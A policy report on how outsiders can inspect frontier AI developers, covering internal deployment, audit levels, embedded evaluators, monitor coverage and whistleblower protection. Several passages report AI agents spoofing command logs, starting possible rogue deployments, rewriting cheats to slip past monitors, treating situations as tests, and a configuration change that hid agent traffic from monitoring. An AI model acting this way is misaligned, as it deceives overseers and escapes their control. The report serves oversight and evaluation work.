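# Inspecting frontier AI developers and protecting their whistleblowers

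## What outsiders cannot see inside a frontier AI developer

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Industry leaders have long predicted superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No model had reached that point by late November 2026, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that recent breakthroughs at both companies had shocked researchers. The public has a stake in how dangerous these models are and how well their developers control them, but most of the evidence is stored on the companies' servers or known only to their staff. The two main ways to get it out are inspection by a government or independent body and legal protection for employees who report what they know.

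Here, "superintelligence" keeps its older, narrower meaning. On September 29, 2026, an executive order told US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). That usage covers even an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The title of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary company commitments from the same day, likewise refers to AI in general.

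### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic began using it internally weeks before publishing its system card in April 2026. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's training, tests and risks.

A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and code and then shaping its behavior with further examples and rewards. This process leaves behind datasets, records of computing power, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in training. An examiner who runs the same test on a series of checkpoints can find out when a dangerous skill or a habit of deception first appeared. Anthropic also had a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, which is the version to test for what the model could do without safeguards. The system card describes some of this material but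 gave readers access to none of it. Its few paragraphs on training data mention web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Most of its test results concern the final checkpoint.

Anthropic is not unusual in this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. Part of the drop came from rewriting many of the indicators and adding new companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave a figure for its training compute in 2024 and none in 2025.

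Outsiders see more of the test results, mostly as scores. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish plenty of evaluations but seldom describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions will score too well. Mythos Preview also hit the ceiling on many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied on performance trends and on reports from internal users that it called "inherently subjective". The same problem had arisen with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, Anthropic based its conclusion that the model could not easily automate entry-level researchers' jobs primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. An outsider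 with access only to the model could not have reconstructed that evidence.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before using a model internally. The review checked whether the model would behave as intended and leave the company's own infrastructure undamaged. Internal use began on February 24, 2026, and new evidence then accumulated in activity logs, monitoring alerts, incident records and the memories of the people using the model. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) pointed out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviors emerged only during monitored internal use, after the review was over. Outsiders who read Anthropic's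 latest Risk Report in those weeks would have found no model in it more capable than Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had clearly surpassed.

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why this stage is so hard for outsiders to observe. Once a product is on the market, users report problems, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it, whether or not its maker cooperates. None of this happens with a model in internal use. Such a model may also run with looser safeguards than any customer's version and with wider permissions, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs.

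The law gives governments limited information about what happens inside these companies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But Kwon and Casper stress that the companies write the summaries and keep the underlying test data, and that neither law sets up an independent way to check what they report. They read EU law as requiring the detailed model report when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal system, regulators mainly get the safety framework, which is the developer's published rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and responding when they appear. *Responsible Reporting for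 Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed giving governments far more information, including descriptions of ongoing training runs and their reward functions.

Serious outside scrutiny of a model normally begins when it is released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for cyber defense, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Most readers of its system card therefore could not check the document against the model. Government organizations and other outside groups had also tested the model, and Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment.

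### Why the gap widens as AI does more of the research

Mythos Preview was an internal model for only weeks, but later models may stay internal much longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) argued that developers may have strong strategic and economic reasons to keep their most advanced systems inside the company for as long as those systems are in use. A model that can do AI research helps its owner build the next model, and selling access to it gives competitors some of that help.

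By November 2026, Mills had reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Unreleased models had been behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that seems right. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but staff and automated agents still use it where nobody outside can watch.

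The best-documented example of the gap is the speed of research. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out its two conditions: capabilities must be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must be a plausible cause. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a version it kept private, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said that a figure above two seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.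 The public statement was not false, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October investigating the pace of AI development at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it examined internal scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),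 METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already passed the dramatic-acceleration threshold. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic went only as far as "may imminently meet".

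The public cannot settle the disagreement. Anthropic had a contractual right to redact information from the inspector's public report, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it used that right on a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That reason deserves to be taken seriously, since evidence about how to accelerate AI research is useful to anyone trying to do so. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry, that news of one company shifting computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. If so, publication alone will never give outsiders all the information they lack, and somebody has to see the material in confidence.

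Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in written reports, because regulators can later hold those reports against them. They concede that a report's contents are hard to confirm without access to the models and the systems around them. The 1.97 episode suggests that lying may be a smaller problem than careful wording, which can leave outsiders nearly as badly informed.

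Timing also limits what outsiders can see. If research runs at double speed, a quarterly summary covers what used to be half a year of progress. Internal models also change in small steps. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. No single change is large enough to trigger a disclosure under the company's own criteria.

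### The proposal to send in inspectors

The best-known call for inspectors came from a developer. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. They defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks). The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The proposed body would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed systems and how they secured them. Tracking computing power and energy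 use would help make this workable. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow before any international body existed.

The three founders wanted models below the threshold left alone, including the systems of 2023. Around the same time, Quartz reported that Altman was making a broader case for a new agency to license the development of large-scale models, with safety standards and auditing requirements. This kind of inspection has plenty of precedent in other industries. Kwon and Casper point to US nuclear facilities, where government inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins.

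The 2023 post did not mention employees who report problems. Employees themselves called for whistleblower protections, most visibly in the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. OpenAI has since taken up both ideas at the national level. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) conceded that policymakers have "limited visibility" into how far AI is accelerating its own development. It asked for whistleblower protections, annual independent audits, and periodic outside assessments that would include highly capable internal deployments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend mitigations, but it could not block a release and would have less power than the international authority proposed in 2023.

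### Evaluation, audit, inspection and whistleblowing

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It needs little beyond access to the model, and it can find abilities the developer missed. But it gives little information about the company, such as whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

Inspection is the examination of a developer's models, records, premises and staff by people the developer does not employ. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups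 of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust. METR could not have reached that conclusion by testing the models alone, because opportunity depends on the company's safeguards. Participation was voluntary, and any of the four companies could have dropped out without the public knowing.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company for weeks or months with nearly the same access as an employee. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

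An audit is an inspection that checks a developer against a stated standard or its own claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a light audit based solely on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication, but it removed nothing. Audits are good at exposing claims that go beyond their evidence, but weak on anything that neither the standard nor the developer's claims mention.

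A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to retaliate against the person who made it. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, lawsuits and any other harm done to people because they reported. Insiders can reveal things that don't appear in the files an inspector receives, such as a test that a manager told the team not to run. But Kwon and Casper observe that whistleblowing works only if insiders recognize a problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their careers. Most employees also see only their own part of the company, and some will be mistaken.

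*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended both whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation as ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose. The two work well together because insiders can tell inspectors what to ask for. Kwon and Casper use a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, to show how hard it is for outsiders to know this. The bill would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But officials could use this sweeping power only if they already knew which company to approach and what to request, and a system used only inside a company gives them no reason to ask. If an employee tells an official a model's internal name and the week its monitors raised an alarm, the official can request the model's logs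 from that week and check whether the employee was right.

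## Choosing what to inspect and how much access to require

An inspector without a tip from an employee must decide what to ask for. This is easier if the inspector starts with the questions the inspection has to answer, then works out which records, tests and interviews would answer them. Seven questions cover most of what a government would want to know about a frontier developer.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
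|---|---|
| What can the models do? | Tests on several checkpoints and on a version without safeguards; reruns of the developer's own tests; attempts to draw out abilities that a model is hiding |
| How much computing power did the developer use, and for what? | Records of how it allocated its chips; training logs; electricity and purchase records to compare with them |
| How does it use models internally? | A list of internal models and agents with their tasks, permissions and passwords; activity logs; interviews with the staff who run them |
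| Does monitoring work? | The rules that decide which activity gets monitored; live attacks on the monitors; the queue of warnings and how long each one waited for a reviewer |
| How well does it protect model weights? | The location of every copy; the people and agents able to read it; access logs; a staged theft |
| Did it report incidents? | Internal incident logs, monitoring alerts and staff accounts, compared with the reports it sent to the authorities |
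| Did it follow its safety framework? | Dated test results, release checklists and decision records; interviews about how managers really made the decisions |

Internal agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) produce far more activity than people can read, so developers use other models to monitor them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest checking whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they detect harmful behavior, and whether somebody reviews their warnings in time to prevent harm. Coverage figures can mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector should therefore study the rules that route activity to monitors and try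 to get around them. When METR's David Rein did this at Anthropic, changing one setting disguised an agent's traffic and made monitoring much less likely. The monitors also missed all calls to subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task.

When a developer uses AI agents internally, the crucial evidence is what each agent can access. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. An inspector there would want to know what the other agents can access and who decided that they could run without a sandbox.

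Computing power is harder to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe "compute accounting" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). This means tracking computing power closely enough to confirm that the developer used it as described. A gap in the accounts could mean that the company is hiding a training run, or only that it keeps poor records. Compute accounting is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect lighter audits to take the company's figures on trust. The accounts also cover only the data centers that the inspector knows about.

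*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an inspector turn a developer's safety framework into a list of concrete controls and check whether the developer followed each one. If a framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, the inspector looks for the date of the test, the date of the release and the person who signed. Written policies and organization charts show only how a company intends to behave, so inspectors also need interviews and technical records to learn what it did. A company can comply perfectly with a weak framework, but Homewood and colleagues leave the adequacy of the rules to a separate review.

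An inspector can answer one of these questions correctly and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part. A developer may control its best-known product well while an internal research model has much wider permissions. A test result may stop being valid when engineers give the model a new tool or loosen a filter. Safe components can make an unsafe system, for example when software lets a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat make a long series of tool calls. A company can also guard its public interface but leave its stored weights exposed, so a thief could get the model without any of the safeguards.

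### From a finished model to an employee's access

The easiest form of access to grant is querying the finished model as a customer would. One working demonstration obtained this way is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability. Failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that it is absent, since the safeguards may have blocked it or the evaluator may not have known how to bring it out. Access to several checkpoints and to a version without safeguards removes some of that doubt. White-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity, lets the evaluator retrain the model or look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Evaluators still need logs, documents and conversations with staff to answer questions about the company itself.

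Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are, as they stress, very uncertain.

| Level | Access and duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled testing to find; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
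| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews, for months | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything, for several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
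| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might become possible in 2027 with early investment. The cost estimates may be too low. In one investigation at OpenAI that included six days on site, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent about $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis alone.

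Charnock and colleagues define employee-equivalent access as access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. The developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. Such access would supply most of the evidence for an AAL-2 audit and, if it continued for years, some of the evidence for AAL-3. It falls well short of AAL-4, because a company that hid a training run from inspectors would probably hide it from most of its employees too. Companies may also offer less access than the name suggests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the access OpenAI agreed to in November does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) demands disclosure of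 the access evaluators actually received.

### Apollo Research's case against testing only the final checkpoint

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), thinks this misses the main dangers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the harm a misaligned model could do during internal deployment, long before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Tests of the final model also reveal little about the company's controls, and the model may recognize that it is being tested.

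Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds an argument for inspecting checkpoints from earlier in training. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and its developers cannot follow its reasoning, and halfway through training one of these conditions may not yet hold. A checkpoint from that stage could openly show a tendency to game the training process, and later training could hide the tendency without removing it. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely. As of July 2026, nobody had seen such a schemer emerge in ordinary training, so the argument remains a prediction. It is still a good reason to inspect earlier checkpoints, particularly since evaluators can do so while training continues and need not delay a release.

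Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and rewards, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a company notices something alarming in a model's written reasoning and responds by training it on nicer-looking examples. Doing this once is reasonable, but after many rounds the reasoning may look clean only because the company trained it to look that way. An evaluator who saw only the final model could not tell.

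Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method based on claims: the developer states what it believes about safety, and evaluators try to verify or falsify it and report publicly. Apollo concentrates on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently make four claims:

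- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Evaluators need different evidence for each claim. For the claim about training, they need to see the rewards and the data. Charnock and colleagues describe a relevant error at Anthropic, where the reward in 8% of training episodes depended partly on the model's private working notes. This may have taught the model to tidy up its reasoning, which would also weaken any claim that the company can detect subversive thoughts by reading that reasoning. The claim about detection also depends on the monitors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026)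 break it into narrower questions, including whether monitors run in every internal setting, whether they would catch a rogue deployment, and whether they can themselves be trusted.

Evaluators could read clean transcripts for years without proving that a model never attempted subversion internally, though one confirmed attempt would disprove it.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a developer has ten million transcripts of internal agent work, each recording an agent's reasoning, commands and results. Evaluators draw 3,000 at random, read them all and find no subversion.

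Suppose 3,000 transcripts are drawn at random from ten million and none is subversive. If the true share of subversive transcripts is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true share were higher, more than 95% of such samples would include at least one subversive transcript. But a share of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 subversive transcripts among the ten million.

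Reading more transcripts lowers the limit, but slowly. The evaluators would have to read about 300,000 to bring it down to 100 cases, and 9.5 million to have a 95% chance of finding a case that occurred only once. They do better by concentrating on dangerous work. If 50,000 of the transcripts come from agents that can alter model weights or launch training runs, a random sample of 3,000 from that group that contains no cases puts the limit for the group at about 50. The evaluators can also run an automated monitor over all ten million transcripts and read whatever it flags.

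All this assumes that a reviewer recognizes every case in the sample. If reviewers catch only a share *s*, the bound rises to 3/(3,000 × *s*). Charnock and colleagues cite research in which monitors caught, on average, 52% of bad behavior without seeing the agent's reasoning and 80% when they could see it. The limit of 10,000 cases becomes about 19,000 at the lower rate and 12,500 at the higher one. Detection may be worse against an agent trying to hide. When Anthropic let a model repeatedly rewrite its detected cheats while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below the alarm threshold, though the company considers that test unrealistically harsh.

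The calculation also assumes that the logs are complete and accurate. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained spoofing, in which agents falsified the record of the commands they had run. Those agents were already misbehaving, so everyday logs may be better. But if the ten million transcripts covered only 90% of the activity, about 1.1 million more would be missing and could not be sampled. The same problem arises if the developer chooses which transcripts to hand over, even in good faith, because the sample is then no longer random.

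If the 3,000 transcripts came from tests instead of real work, the bound would describe only how the model behaves in tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where reviewers using interpretability tools concluded that in 43% of the transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Apollo Research (2026) sees evaluation awareness as a reason to give outsiders white-box access. That access could help them notice when a model treats a situation as a test, but they would still have to find out how it behaves when it doesn't.

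### Whether access amounts to evidence

The warning in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to all of these arrangements. A company can tell the public that it has let evaluators in before they have learned anything. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. The evaluators with 3,000 clean transcripts measured how often reviewers noticed subversion in logged work over a certain period. They can put a limit on the rate of noticeable cases in that work, but they cannot conclude that the model is safe.

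Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions the value of checking companies' claims at all, because their statements about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and devise ways to test them, as scientists do. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can judge the conclusions and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

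Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Apollo's method, because Apollo wrote the four claims itself instead of taking whatever a company chose to assert. The claims still need to be more specific. The claim that a developer would detect subversive reasoning becomes testable once it specifies the monitor, the kinds of reasoning and a minimum catch rate, such as nine out of ten planted examples. Evaluators also need some time to explore without a checklist, to cover dangers that no claim mentions. One example is the setting that disguised agents' traffic at Anthropic, a flaw METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Access revealed nothing there until Rein used it to attack the monitors, but an outsider without access would probably never have thought to try.

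### The risk of theft

Each person with deep access adds to the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to break into Capital One's cloud storage, exposing banking data. Frontier developers have more to lose than most companies because their secrets could help a rival or a hostile state build dangerous models.

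How well a developer can protect a secret depends largely on how much information the secret contains. Apollo points out that training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so the developer can keep all analysis on its own machines and limit how much data leaves them. The same precaution works for model weights. But a few sentences can convey an algorithmic trick or a model's architecture, and the developer cannot make an evaluator forget them. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues would add a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, much as US law bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from paid work for the banks they supervised. Charnock and colleagues also note that a developer's own employees may be free to go straight to a rival, so an evaluator under these restrictions could be a smaller risk. The comparison is reasonable, but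 evaluators still add to the risk that employees already pose.

Working on site can be safer than working remotely. A remote evaluator needs login credentials that work over the internet, and attackers often get into organizations by stealing credentials. On site, the developer can supply the computers, log every file that visitors open and check their notes before they leave. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to a bank's systems.

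Evaluators need security measures to protect the information developers share with them. METR refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's output, and has its security tested at least once a year. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also have secrets to keep from the developer, such as private test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests in which both sides keep secrets.

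Some methods reduce what evaluators have to see. Apollo suggests that evaluators could write instructions for a grading model, which the developer would run on its own training data before sending back the scores. Evaluators would almost certainly need to see some of the raw data to improve those instructions, so Apollo also suggests starting with an old training run or a narrow slice of a recent one.

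Inspectors should get only the access they need to answer the question under investigation. To check whether monitors cover every internal agent, an inspector needs the routing rules and the logs, but not the model's architecture. Checking whether training encouraged subversion requires the rewards and some of the training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. If the developer refuses to share them, the inspector should report the developer's claims about this as unverified.

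## Choosing who inspects and on what authority

If a developer refuses to share its training data, an invited evaluator can do little more than report the refusal. A regulator with the right legal powers could require the developer to share it, though the regulator's staff might understand the data less well. All four main candidates for inspector involve trade-offs of this kind.

| Inspector | Independence | Skill | Pay | Power to compel | Ability to publish |
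|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators invited by the company, such as METR or Apollo Research | The company picks them and can decline to renew | High, but concentrated in a few small teams | The company, donors or both | None | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Accredited private auditors, who work with official approval | Depends on who assigns and pays them | Uneven, since the profession barely exists | Usually the company | Only what a law or contract gives them | A law can require a public report |
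| Government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No company money, but open to political pressure | Good at testing models, short of staff | Taxpayers | Usually none | The government decides |
| Regulators with statutory powers, such as the EU's AI Office | As for institutes | Often has to be hired in | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | Can demand information and punish refusal | Limited by confidentiality rules |

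The inspectors with technical skill are mostly not the ones with legal power. METR has no authority over anyone, yet few regulators would probably have found the flaw that METR's David Rein found in Anthropic's monitoring.

OpenAI's proposed federal framework would rely on both government testing by CAISI and private assessors, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) saw problems with each. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating it, so the evaluations would constrain them only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. The framework also assumes an industry of private assessors that somebody would have to build from scratch. The Institute thought that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

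*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that private bodies should oversee AI developers because a central regulator would adapt too slowly. The government would authorize several of these bodies to certify developers, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Participation would be voluntary, but developers that took part would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when customers misused their models. Ball would also have these bodies oversee the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because individual models change almost weekly.

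That last idea fits what inspectors have learned about internal deployment. The rest of Ball's proposal is harder to accept as a way to oversee frontier developers. A reckless developer could stay out of a voluntary scheme, and certifiers competing for about five customers would have strong reasons to please each one. Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom include government oversight of the certifiers. The two proposals also differ on lawsuits. The Institute treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for its other measures, while Ball would reduce that liability to get companies to join.

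### The comparison with bank examiners

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, keeps teams of examiners at the largest US national banks all year. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but no bank chooses its examiners or saves money by sending them away.

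METR's staff at Anthropic resemble these examiners mainly in that they work inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. They cannot put anyone under oath, and they are there at Anthropic's invitation, but Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment.

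Invited evaluators inform the public better than bank examiners do. Bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not reveal even its own rating. METR published its overall conclusions about Anthropic and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Regulators may also fail to use their legal powers well. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix problems they already knew about. An AI regulator with bank examiners' access and powers would also need deadlines for fixing problems, and should probably publish more than bank examiners do.

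### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Nolan (2026) reported on September 12, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Amodei had promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea great the same day. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of embedding outsiders.

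Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on October 15 that METR's team had started. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is providing a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz thought the agreements plausibly did satisfy the Accord, which requires much less than the pledge.

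President Trump signed that Accord on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, despite Nadella's post. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, which a company can do without giving anyone the access an employee has.

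The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have set minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

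The controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditor deadline also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check a company only against the company's own claims or someone else's standard.

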